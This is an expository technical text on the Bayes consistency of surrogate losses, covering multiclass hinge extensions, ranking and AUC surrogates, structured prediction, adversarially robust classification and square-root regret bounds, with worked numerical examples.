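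Replacing the hinge with a smooth convex function $\varphi$ does not restore consistency. If $\varphi$ has a negative slope at zero, the tangent line there gives the lower bound $\varphi(0) + (1-2p)\,|\varphi'(0)|\,g$, and equal scores are again optimal when no class has a majority. The inconsistency comes from the kink in the maximum over classes, which remains when the hinge is smoothed.

A non-convex $\varphi$ can help. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives bounds for a version built on the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$ and stays there. An output that scores class $y$ highest then has an expected loss of at least $1-p_y$, and the best output has an expected loss of $1 - \max_c p_c$, so the excess surrogate loss is never smaller than the excess zero-one loss. However, like the zero-one loss, this loss is flat wherever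 the true class scores below another class.

### A geometric test

Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found a test for all such extensions. Every score vector gives a loss for each possible label, and these $K$ losses are the coordinates of a point $z$. Let $S$ be the set of all such points and their weighted averages. For a message with label probabilities $p$, the conditional surrogate risk is the inner product $\langle p, z\rangle$. Minimising it means sliding a plane perpendicular to $p$ towards $S$ until it touches. The decision is then the class with the smallest coordinate of $z$.

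Several planes with different tilts may touch $S$ at the same corner. The decision there has to be right for all the corresponding probabilities, since $z$ does not reveal which of them is the true one. The test therefore requires, at every boundary point $z$ and for every probability vector $p$ whose plane touches $S$ there,

$$\arg\min(z) \subseteq \arg\max(p).$$

In other words, every class with the smallest loss must be one of the most probable classes. Tewari and Bartlett call a set with this property admissible. If the loss treats all classes alike, it is Bayes consistent exactly when $S$ and its projections onto the first 2, 3, …, $K$ coordinates are all admissible.

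A boundary point always passes if it has a single smallest coordinate or if only one plane touches it, so only corners at which several classes tie for the smallest loss can fail. The Crammer-Singer loss has such a corner at $(1,1,1)$, the point for equal scores. The planes for the probabilities $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$ both touch $S$ there, and no decision is right for both.

Jason Weston and Chris Watkins add up the hinge losses against all the other classes instead of taking the largest. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for wanted, 0.35 for advertising and 0.25 for fraud. The conditional risk is smallest at the scores $(1,1,0)$, where the losses are 1, 1 and 4 and the risk is 1.75. These scores correctly rule out fraud but tie the other two classes. The scores $(1, 1+1/n, 0)$ have conditional risk $1.75 + 0.3/n$ and decode to advertising, with a true excess risk of 0.05,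 while $(1+1/n, 1, 0)$ has conditional risk $1.75+0.2/n$ and decodes correctly to wanted. Again, only some near-optimal scores decode to the wrong class. Smoothing does help here, because with the squared hinge $S$ has no corners and the loss is consistent.

Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba penalise the scores of the wrong classes and require all scores to sum to zero. With the hinge and three classes, the corners of $S$ are $(0,3,3)$, $(3,0,3)$ and $(3,3,0)$. Each has a single smallest coordinate, so the loss is consistent. For the message with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the minimum expected loss is 1.8, and scores that give a wrong decision have an expected loss of at least 1.95.

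The table gives Tewari and Bartlett's results for these extensions with three choices of $\varphi$, each of which is consistent for two classes.

| Extension | Loss for label $y$ | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer-Singer | $\max_{c\neq y}\varphi(s_y-s_c)$ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weston-Watkins | $\sum_{c\neq y}\varphi(s_y-s_c)$ | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba | $\sum_{c\neq y}\varphi(-s_c)$, scores sum to zero | Passes | Passes | Passes |
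| Own score only | $\varphi(s_y)$, scores sum to zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row fails even with the smooth exponential loss, and shows why the test needs the projections. Suppose a message has class probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Since the third class never occurs, its score can fall without limit, which lets the other two scores grow together. The scores $(n, 2n, -3n)$ have expected loss $0.6e^{-n} + 0.4e^{-2n}$, which tends to zero, but they always pick the second class, so the error rate stays 0.2 above the minimum. Swapping the first two scores gives a sequence that always picks the most probable class.

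The Lee-Lin-Wahba form is not consistent for every $\varphi$ that is consistent with two classes. Tewari and Bartlett's counterexample is $\max(1-2t,\ 2-t,\ 0)$, which is smooth at zero but has a corner at $-1$. With class probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the unique minimum is at the scores $(1,1,-2)$, another tie between the two most probable classes. A slight change in the scores can make either of them the predicted class. *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (2023) uses the same notion of admissibility to analyse a newer family of margin losses.

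### Ranking from pairwise comparisons

A search engine has to put results in order, and what it learns from users is mostly that they preferred one result to another. The natural true loss is pairwise disagreement, which adds a penalty for every stated preference that the ranking violates. The usual surrogates give each item a score $s_i$ and charge $\varphi(s_i - s_j)$ for every preference of $i$ over $j$. (Reward models for language models learn from comparisons in a similar way.)

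Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, showed that finding the ranking with the lowest expected disagreement is NP-hard, even when all the probabilities are known. A consistent surrogate that could be minimised efficiently would solve this problem, so none exists unless P = NP. To examine whether surrogates work when preferences nearly agree, Duchi and colleagues defined a low-noise condition under which, if users on balance prefer item 1 to item 2 and item 2 to item 3, their net preference for item 1 over item 3 must be at least the sum of the other two net preferences. Convex pairwise surrogates are inconsistent even under this condition.

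One of their proofs uses three items and these comparisons.

| Preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.24 |

The net preferences are 0.25 for 1 over 2, 0.01 for 2 over 3 and 0.26 for 1 over 3, so the low-noise condition holds. The best order is 1, 2, 3, which violates only the preference for 3 over 1 and has a true risk of 0.24.

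When $\varphi$ is the logistic loss, setting the derivatives of the surrogate risk to zero gives a unique minimum, at which item 1 scores 0.79 above item 3 and item 2 scores 2.47 below item 3. This ranks the items 1, 3, 2, with a true risk of 0.25, which is 0.01 above the lowest possible. The excess is small but unavoidable near the minimum, because raising item 2 level with item 3 requires the surrogate risk to rise by about 0.054. The lower bound with a convex link therefore works in this case, since all outputs with near-optimal surrogate risk are wrong.

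The error arises because users disagree about the order of items 1 and 3 but never about the order of items 1 and 2. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of items 1 and 2 grows, while the disagreement keeps item 3's score close to item 1's. Only one comparison in a hundred favors item 2 over item 3.

Duchi and colleagues prove this kind of failure for every convex $\varphi$ that meets a mild growth condition, and for versions that weight each comparison or require a larger margin for stronger preferences. They propose a linear loss in which a preference of $i$ over $j$ contributes $s_j - s_i$, and a strictly convex penalty on each score keeps the scores from diverging. With the penalty $s_i^2/2$, the optimal score of an item is the sum of its net preferences over all other items. In the example, the scores are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which give the right order.

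The linear loss is consistent only under a noise condition, which requires that the net preferences form no cycle and that item $i$ have a higher total than item $k$ whenever users on balance prefer $i$ to $k$.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, instead changed the data by combining many partial judgements about the same query, for instance by averaging them, before applying a surrogate. This can help in the example because the opposing preferences between items 1 and 3 cancel, and the remaining weights of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.26 all favour the order 1, 2, 3. The pairwise logistic loss on these net weights can approach zero only in that order, since ranking item 3 above item 2 adds at least $0.01\ln 2$ to the loss. The method needs enough judgements per query to estimate the averages, which limits its use for rare queries.

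### AUC and scores shared between pairs

Some ranking problems start from binary labels. For example, a spam filter may only need to rank spam above wanted mail, so that staff can review the top of the list. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outranks a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. Sorting messages by their probability $\eta$ of being spam maximizes the AUC.

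*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) studies surrogates that assign the loss $\varphi(f(x)-f(x'))$ when $x$ is positive and $x'$ is negative. Minimizing the hinge loss on any single pair of messages gives the right order, but the hinge loss is still inconsistent for AUC.

One case of their counterexample has three equally common messages with $\eta$ equal to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. The hinge risk below omits a constant and a common factor.

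| Scores of the three messages | Hinge risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.090 | 0.582 |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 1.100 | 0.594 |
| 0.1, 0, 1 | 1.115 | 0.571 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.190 | 0.594 |

The first row is the minimum, but it is wrong because it ties two messages that the best ranking separates, and the AUC counts a tie as half an error. Only some near-optimal outputs are wrong. Moving the second message up slightly gives one with the highest possible AUC, while moving the first up slightly gives one in the wrong order.

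Each pair's hinge risk is lowest when its score difference is exactly 1. If all three differences could be set to 1, the total risk would be 1.04. But the difference between the first and third messages is the sum of the other two, so all three cannot be 1. We therefore cannot minimise the risk separately for each pair, as we can for each input in binary classification.

The exponential and logistic losses avoid the conflict. For the logistic loss, the best difference for a pair is the difference between the log-odds of the two messages, and for the exponential loss it is half of that. Scoring each message by its log-odds, or by half its log-odds for the exponential loss, therefore gives every pair its best difference. Gao and Zhou prove that the true excess is at most the square root of the surrogate excess for the exponential loss and at most twice the square root for the logistic loss.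 They also prove that any convex, differentiable and non-increasing $\varphi$ with a negative slope at zero is consistent for AUC. This includes the squared hinge and a hinge with its corner rounded off, however slightly.

The pairwise logistic loss is thus consistent for AUC but inconsistent for pairwise disagreement. With binary labels, the weight of a comparison is the product $\eta(x)(1-\eta(x'))$, so the log-odds are additive across comparisons. In general, the weights need not have this form. In the earlier example, item 1 always beats item 2 and item 2 always beats item 3, but item 1 beats item 3 only two times in three, and no set of scores fits all three frequencies.

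### No convex loss on one score per item

The failures so far concern particular losses, but *On the (Non-)Existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012) shows that no surrogate convex in the scores is consistent for pairwise disagreement when a model gives each item one score and ranks by sorting. The same holds for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two measures that search engines use. Average precision takes each relevant result, computes the share of results at or above its position that are relevant, and averages these shares. Expected reciprocal rank is the expected value of one over the position at which a user finds a satisfying result and stops.

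An example with three items shows where convexity causes difficulty for pairwise disagreement. Suppose each judgement is one of the preferences 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, with probability 1/3 each. The orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 are optimal, violating one preference each, while the other three orders violate two. Swapping two neighbours in an optimal order always produces a suboptimal one, so scores cannot move continuously from one optimal order to another without passing through a suboptimal order or a tie.

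For any non-negative surrogate that is convex in the scores, the score vectors whose surrogate excess is below some small $\delta$ form a convex set, so the set contains the line segment between any two of them. If two of them have different orders, that segment crosses a tie. The set is also open, so if it contains a tie, it contains both ways of breaking the tie, one of which is bad. If the set contains no bad order, all its members must therefore have the same order, say 1-2-3.

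If the preference for 1 over 2 becomes slightly rarer than the other two, the best order is 2-3-1, which violates only that preference. But the surrogate risk has hardly changed, so any scores whose risk is close enough to the new minimum are also within $\delta$ of the old minimum, and they still give 1-2-3. Therefore, for every surrogate of this form, either some near-optimal outputs are wrong for the balanced cycle, or all of them are wrong for a distribution close to it. Unlike the argument from NP-hardness, this one does not assume P ≠ NP.

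### How many scores a convex surrogate needs

The argument assumed one score per item and a decoding map that sorts, but a model could output more scores and decode them differently. In *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2016) define the convex calibration dimension of a true loss as the smallest number of scores for which some convex surrogate, with some decoding map, is consistent.

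An upper limit comes from asking what a model needs to know to make the best decision. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, write the true loss of decision $z$ on label $y$ as

$$L(z,y) = \langle \psi(z), \phi(y)\rangle + c,$$

where $\phi(y)$ and $\psi(z)$ are vectors. The expected loss of every decision then depends on the label distribution only through the average of $\phi(Y)$. A model can learn that average with the squared loss, which is convex, and then choose the decision with the lowest estimated loss.

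For pairwise disagreement over $m$ items, knowing the net preference for each pair is enough, which takes $m(m-1)/2$ scores, or 45 for ten items. Ramaswamy and Agarwal show that the required number of scores grows with the square of $m$ for both pairwise disagreement and average precision, so one score per item is not enough for long lists, whatever decoding map is used. Even when the net preferences are known, finding the best order for pairwise disagreement is still NP-hard.

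Other ranking measures are much easier. Discounted cumulative gain adds up the relevance of the results, with smaller weights further down the list. Sorting by expected relevance maximizes its expected value, so one score per item is enough.

For the zero-one loss with $K$ classes, the dimension is $K-1$. The argument from convex sets also shows why a single score cannot handle three classes when the decoding map divides the line into three intervals. Suppose the classes at the two ends have probability 0.4 each and the middle class has 0.2. A slight shift in the probabilities makes either end class the unique best decision, so a consistent surrogate must have near-optimal scores in both end intervals. Since the near-optimal scores themselves form an interval, they include every score that decodes to the middle class, which is the wrong decision.

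### Structured outputs

In structured prediction, the output is an object with many parts, such as a word, a sequence of tags or a segmented image. The structural support vector machine extends the Crammer-Singer loss to such outputs. It is also known as the max-margin Markov network when the scores come from a graph over the parts. If $s(y)$ is the score of a whole output, the surrogate is

$$\max_{y'}\big[L(y,y') + s(y') - s(y)\big].$$

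With the zero-one loss on whole outputs, this surrogate is the Crammer-Singer loss, which is consistent only when one output has a probability above one half. Nowak-Vila and colleagues point out that this condition is much harder to meet when the number of outputs is exponentially large. Suppose a program reads a ten-letter word, and the most probable reading of each letter has probability 0.9, independently of the others. The most probable word then has a probability of only about 0.35. At its minimum, the surrogate gives all words the same score, and only some near-optimal outputs are wrong.

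This result depends on the true loss, however. If $L$ is the share of wrong letters and $s(y)$ is a sum of separate scores for the letters, the maximum splits into one Crammer-Singer loss per letter. At each position in the example, one letter has a clear majority, so the same method now predicts the word correctly. The maximum no longer splits this way when the model also scores pairs of adjacent letters.

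Nowak-Vila and colleagues repair the surrogate by changing the maximum. Instead of the single worst output $y'$, their max-min loss uses the worst probability distribution over outputs, with the expected loss of the best decision against that distribution in place of $L(y,y')$. For ordinary classification with the zero-one loss, it equals

$$1 - s_y + \max_{r}\frac{1}{r}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{r}s_{(i)} - 1\Big),$$

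where $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots$ are the scores in descending order and $r$ runs from 1 to $K$. On the message with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores $(1,0,0)$ reach the minimum of 0.6, and a wrong decision costs at least 0.65. The loss is convex, and its link function is linear: the true excess is at most a constant times the surrogate excess. With three classes the constant is 3, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/3.

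Smooth surrogates can also avoid inconsistency. Conditional random fields, which apply the logistic loss to structured outputs, are consistent if the decoding map takes the true loss into account. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the same trained model can be used for several true losses by changing only the decoding map. The drawback is that the bound on excess true risk is on the order of the square root of the excess surrogate risk, as with the binary logistic loss.

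The Lovász hinge fails in a similar way. Jiaqian Yu and Matthew Blaschko designed it for problems such as image segmentation, where the true loss is a function of the set of misclassified pixels. This function must be submodular, which means that the increase in loss from misclassifying one more pixel never grows as more pixels are misclassified. The surrogate combines the hinge losses of all the pixels using a convex extension of the set function.

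Two pixels are enough for a counterexample. Let the true loss be 1 if at least one pixel is wrong, so that the Lovász hinge is the larger of the two pixels' hinge losses. Suppose both pixels belong to the object with probability 0.4, and each of the other three labellings has probability 0.2. The conditional surrogate risk has a unique minimum of 1, at score 0 for both pixels. The scores $(-1/n, -1/n)$ have risk $1 + 0.6/n$, which approaches the minimum as $n$ grows, but they label both pixels as background, with a true excess risk of 0.2. The scores $(1/n, 1/n)$ have risk $1 + 0.2/n$ and give the optimal labelling, so only some near-optimal scores give a wrong one.

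Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2022) proved in *The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge* that the Lovász hinge is inconsistent unless the set function adds up a fixed penalty for each wrong pixel. They keep the surrogate but change the true loss to let the model abstain on any subset of the pixels, and they give decoding maps that make the surrogate consistent for the new loss. In the two-pixel example, abstaining on both pixels has a loss of 0.5, half that of a mistake, while the best guess has an expected loss of 0.6, so two scores of zero are the right answer. The equal scores of the Crammer-Singer loss on the 40 per cent message can also be read as an abstention, but this helps only a user who can accept one.

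## Why convex surrogates fail for adversarial robustness

When an adversary can alter the inputs in binary classification, training can no longer choose the best score for each input separately. Shared scores cause the same difficulty for AUC.

The usual model assumes the worst case. The adversary knows the classifier and the true label, and can move each input anywhere within a fixed distance $r$ before the model classifies it. The true risk, called the adversarial risk, is the probability that some point within reach gets the wrong decision:

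$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\mathbf{1}\{\text{decision at } x' \neq Y\}\Big].$$

Adversarial training puts a margin loss in place of the indicator and minimises the adversarial surrogate risk,

$$R_{\varphi,\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\varphi\big(Yf(x')\big)\Big].$$

Convex choices of $\varphi$ are common in practice, as *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes.

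Suppose there are only two messages, A and B, which are equally common, and the adversary can turn either into the other. Of the recipients, 90 per cent consider A spam and 20 per cent consider B spam. Without an adversary, the best filter blocks A and delivers B, with an error rate of 0.15. With the adversary, that filter is always wrong, because the adversary can choose whichever message gets the wrong decision. The best filter now treats both messages alike. Blocking both has an adversarial risk of 0.45, and delivering both has a risk of 0.55. If only 70 per cent of recipients considered A spam, these two figures would swap, and the best decision on B would change from blocking to delivering even though 20 per cent of recipients would still consider it spam.

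We therefore cannot minimise the risk one input at a time, which was the first step in the earlier proofs for binary classification. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex margin loss is consistent in this setting.

### Jensen's inequality at a coin toss

For a convex loss and any score $a$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\tfrac12\varphi(a) + \tfrac12\varphi(-a) \ \ge\ \varphi(0).$$

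The left side is the conditional surrogate risk at an input whose two labels are equally likely. A score of zero attains the bound, so the lowest conditional risk there, $H(1/2)$, is $\varphi(0)$. For the logistic loss, the conditional risk is 0.693 at a score of zero and 0.813 at a score of 1 or −1.

Without an adversary, this does no harm, because either prediction is optimal when both labels are equally likely. With an adversary, it can cause errors. A model's scores around an input can be very close to zero, some positive and some negative, which lets the adversary force a mistake whichever label occurs.

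Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. They consider losses that are continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that tend to zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$H(1/2) < \varphi(0).$$

By Jensen's inequality no convex loss meets this condition, including those that pass the ordinary test of a negative derivative at zero.

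### One point with the opposite sign

Suppose the two classes are equally common and both uniformly distributed on a ball of diameter $r$, so the adversary can move any input to any other. The model $f_n$ assigns the score $1/n$ to the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ to every other point.

The adversary moves the input off the centre if the label is 1 and to the centre if the label is −1. The margin is $-1/n$ in both cases, so the adversarial surrogate risk is $\varphi(-1/n)$, which tends to $\varphi(0)$ as $n$ grows. No model can have a lower risk than $\varphi(0)$, because that is the optimum even without an adversary. But the adversary succeeds on every input, so the adversarial error is 1 for every $n$. A model that makes the same decision everywhere has an error of 1/2. With the logistic loss, the excess surrogate risk falls from 0.051 at $n = 10$ to 0.005 at $n = 100$, while the excess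 adversarial error stays at 0.5.

Frank and Niles-Weed adapted this version from Meunier and colleagues. The original puts all the probability on a single input, whose two labels are equally likely, and gives that input a score with the opposite sign to its neighbours' scores. In the version on the ball, the centre has probability zero, so its score would not affect any risk without an adversary.

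The constant scores $1/n$ also approach the surrogate minimum, and their adversarial error is the optimal 1/2, so only some near-optimal models are wrong, as with the perceptron loss. Every exact minimiser of the surrogate also minimises adversarial error here, at least for convex losses that are consistent in ordinary classification. If a model has scores of both signs within the adversary's reach, the loss is at least $\varphi(0)$ for each label and strictly greater for one of them, so the model is not a minimiser. A definition of consistency based only on minimisers would therefore miss the failure. Frank and Niles-Weed show that checking minimisers (allowing infinite scores) is equivalent to checking sequences in ordinary binary classification, but not when there is an adversary.

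*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already reported that convex losses fail for linear models, and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* reported that they fail for neural networks as well. Meunier and colleagues object that these earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because an input whose two labels are equally likely gets a score of zero and therefore an error of 1 instead of 1/2. The counterexample on the ball has no scores of zero, so it does not depend on the convention.

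### Losses that keep scores away from zero

A loss can satisfy the condition only if it makes indecision expensive.

| Loss | $\varphi(0)$ | $H(1/2)$ | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{v})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{v-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $\rho$-margin, $\min(1, \max(0, 1-v/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

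Non-convex losses can fail too, as the plain sigmoid does. Its values at $a$ and $-a$ add up to 1, so when both labels are equally likely, every score is equally good, including zero. Shifting the curve to the right raises its value at zero but leaves the limits at both ends unchanged, so large scores of either sign become better than small ones. Meunier and colleagues proposed such shifted losses and conjectured that they are consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirmed.

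The proof of that theorem recovers a form of the risk that can be analyzed one input at a time. Minimax theorems imply that the lowest adversarial risk equals the highest ordinary Bayes risk that the adversary could create by moving the data before seeing the model. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) provides these theorems for surrogates. The attacked distribution is the result of the adversary's best such move, and $\eta^*$ is the probability of the label 1 under it. If a sequence of models approaches the adversarial surrogate minimum, it also approaches the ordinary surrogate minimum on the attacked distribution. In the limit, the adversary also cannot increase the surrogate loss by attacking the models in any other way.

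Consistency also requires that the adversary gain no errors from other attacks. This isn't guaranteed when scores are close to zero, because the sign can change while the loss barely does. The condition $H(1/2) < \varphi(0)$ rules this out. Since $H$ is largest at 1/2, the lowest conditional risk at any input is at most $H(1/2)$, whereas a score near zero has a conditional risk near $\varphi(0)$. Scores in some fixed interval around zero therefore have a surrogate excess of at least some fixed $\delta > 0$, and near-optimal models seldom use them.

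For the $\rho$-margin loss, a shorter argument also gives a rate. Any classifier can be represented by a score that equals $\rho$ where it predicts 1 and $-\rho$ where it predicts −1. For this score, the adversarial surrogate loss equals the adversarial zero-one loss on every input, so the optimal surrogate risk is at most the optimal adversarial zero-one risk. The $\rho$-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the optimal surrogate risk is also at least the optimal adversarial zero-one risk. Since the two optimal risks are equal and the surrogate loss is never the smaller one, the excess adversarial zero-one risk of any score is at most its excess surrogate risk.

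These non-convex losses are harder to optimise than convex ones. For any non-increasing loss $\varphi$, the adversary does best by moving the input to the point with the smallest margin, so the training loss is $\varphi$ at that margin. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat below zero, so an input on which the adversary currently succeeds contributes no gradient. The slope of the shifted sigmoid in the table has a magnitude of about 0.00002 at a margin of −10, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. With linear scores, adversarial training on a convex loss is still a convex problem, but these losses lose that convexity. Because a multiclass relative of the $\rho$-margin loss is not convex, *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) derives a smooth version that is easier to optimise and has similar guarantees.

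### Where convex losses still work

The uniform ball is an unusual distribution, and convex losses succeed on many others. The simplest case is when the adversarial risk can be brought to zero, for example because the two classes are more than $2r$ apart. Whenever the adversary succeeds, it has found a point with a margin of zero or less, where the loss is at least $\varphi(0)$. The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by $\varphi(0)$. Since the surrogate risk can also go to zero in this case, minimizing it brings the adversarial error to zero.

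When the classes overlap, whether a convex surrogate fails depends on ties between robust classifiers. In the two-message example, suppose that 80 per cent of recipients consider A spam and 20 per cent consider B spam. Blocking both and delivering both now have the same adversarial risk, 0.5. A model that gives A the score $1/n$ and B the score $-1/n$ blocks A and delivers B, as would be best without an adversary. Its surrogate risk is $\varphi(-1/n)$, which tends to the optimum $\varphi(0)$, but its adversarial error is 1.

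With 90 per cent instead of 80, there is no tie and convex losses work. Scores of opposite signs then give a hinge risk at least 0.1 above the minimum. For the logistic loss the gap is only 0.005, which is nearly a tie, so training that stops early can still produce scores of opposite signs.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) generalizes this to a criterion for distributions with a density. On such a distribution, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same here if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. In the 80 and 20 per cent case, blocking both messages and delivering both do not count as the same. They agree on neither message, so "block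 A, deliver B" would also have to be optimal, but it is always wrong.

If each class is normally distributed on a line, with the same variance and equal frequency, the optimal classifier is unique when the radius $r$ is less than half the distance between the means. Beyond that, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable, and the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2. So convex losses fail in this example only when no classifier can beat guessing against the adversary. If instead the means are equal and the variances differ, the optimal classifier is unique at every radius. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) works out these examples and another in which uniqueness fails at every positive radius, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. The paper leaves open which well-behaved distributions guarantee uniqueness for small radii, and how to check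 uniqueness in general in more than one dimension.

### How fast the adversarial risk falls

Since convex losses fail on some distributions, no single link function can bound their adversarial excess on all of them. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proved bounds that depend on the attacked distribution. If $\eta^*$ is always at least $\beta$ away from 1/2, then

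$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) - R_{\text{adv}}^* \ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R_{\varphi,\text{adv}}(f) - R_{\varphi,\text{adv}}^*}{\varphi(0) - H(1/2-\beta)}.$$

Suppose the inputs lie on two intervals that are at least $2r$ apart, with $\eta = 1/4$ on one and $\eta = 3/4$ on the other. The adversary cannot mix the intervals, and its best strategy is to leave the data unchanged, so $\beta = 1/4$. The true excess is then at most 5.2 times the surrogate excess for the hinge loss and 20 times for the logistic loss. For losses with $H(1/2) < \varphi(0)$, the bound holds even with $\beta = 0$, so it covers every distribution. The bound is not tight, because it gives a factor of 5.2 for the $\rho$-margin loss, while the direct argument gives 1.

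The condition applies to the attacked distribution, and it can fail there even when the original data satisfy it. In the 80 and 20 per cent case, both probabilities are 0.3 away from 1/2. But the adversary can turn every message into A, and half of the resulting copies are spam, so $\eta^*$ is exactly 1/2.

When $\eta^*$ comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equals it with probability zero, Frank has a weaker bound for convex losses. Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that $\eta^*$ is within $z$ of 1/2, replaced by its concave upper envelope if it is not concave. For a small surrogate excess $E$, set $u = \psi^{-1}(E/6)$, where $\psi$ is the psi-transform of the loss. Then the true excess is at most

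$$6u + 6\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{2e\,\pi(u)\ln\frac{1}{2\pi(u)}}\right).$$

This bound tends to zero with $E$, but it can be too large to be useful until $E$ is very small. Take two normal classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, and let $r = 0.5$. The best attack moves each class half a unit towards the other. (This holds when $r$ is less than half the distance between the means. The paper prints the inequality reversed.) The lowest adversarial risk is about 0.36, so no model can have a true excess above 0.64. For the hinge loss, the bound drops below 0.64 only when the surrogate excess is less than about 0.0004. Frank attributes the factor 6 to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

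### Choosing the threshold after training

All these failures occur with the decision threshold set at exactly zero. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) shows that, for a convex loss, the difference in adversarial surrogate risk between two models is an integral, over all decision thresholds $s$, of the difference in their adversarial zero-one risks, with the two kinds of mistake weighted according to $s$. A model with near-optimal surrogate risk can therefore do badly only on a small set of thresholds. In the example on the ball, that set is the interval from $-1/n$ to $1/n$, which always contains zero even as its length shrinks to nothing.

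The paper therefore gets a guarantee for convex losses in which, as Frank points out, the threshold is optimised instead of fixed at zero. On the ball, any threshold above $1/n$ makes the decision the same everywhere and reduces the error from 1 to 1/2. In practice, a designer could compare a few thresholds on held-out data, as long as the attack used is strong enough to estimate the adversarial error.

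## What consistency leaves out: slow transfer and limited model classes

A Bayes consistent surrogate can still lead to a poor classifier because, in practice, training stops before the excess surrogate risk reaches zero and the model can represent only some functions.

### Why smooth losses have a square-root link

The logistic loss has a weaker guarantee than the hinge loss because of inputs whose labels are almost evenly split.

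Take a convex margin loss $\varphi$ that is twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero. Consider an input with $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is small and positive. For scores near zero, a second-order expansion gives

$$C_\eta(\alpha) \approx \varphi(0) - \theta\,|\varphi'(0)|\,\alpha + \tfrac12\varphi''(0)\,\alpha^2.$$

The linear term is small, because almost as many labels pull the score down as up. The quadratic term does not shrink with $\theta$, so it stops the minimiser close to zero, at $\alpha \approx \theta|\varphi'(0)|/\varphi''(0)$. The conditional risk there is lower than at zero by

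$$\psi(\theta) \approx \frac{\varphi'(0)^2}{2\varphi''(0)}\,\theta^2.$$

A score just below zero therefore has a true excess of $\theta$ but a surrogate excess of only about a constant times $\theta^2$. Any link function that is valid on every distribution must then be at least a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess near zero. For the logistic loss, the slope at zero is $-1/2$ and the curvature is $1/4$, so the surrogate excess is about $\theta^2/2$.

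Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) turned this expansion into a theorem in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*. They proved that the best possible link for every loss of this kind grows exactly like a square root near zero, and that the same holds for cross-entropy with any number of classes.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, had already proved that the bound on true regret cannot be smaller than a constant times the square root of the surrogate regret. Their result covers every true loss with finitely many decisions and labels, including ranking and structured prediction. It assumes that the surrogate is consistent and has a locally Lipschitz gradient. It also assumes that the surrogate's expected loss is strongly convex (curves at least as much as some parabola) around an optimal output at which two decisions tie.

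The proof needs a sequence of label distributions that approach the tie. Frongillo and Waggoner show that, for every consistent surrogate and any fixed label distribution, the true excess is at most a constant times the surrogate excess. The constant depends on the distribution, and for the logistic loss it grows without bound as the distribution approaches the tie.

| Recipients who consider the message spam | True excess of the wrong decision | Smallest logistic excess | Ratio |
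|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.2 | 0.0201 | 10 |
| 55 per cent | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 20 |
| 51 per cent | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| 50.1 per cent | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1,000 |

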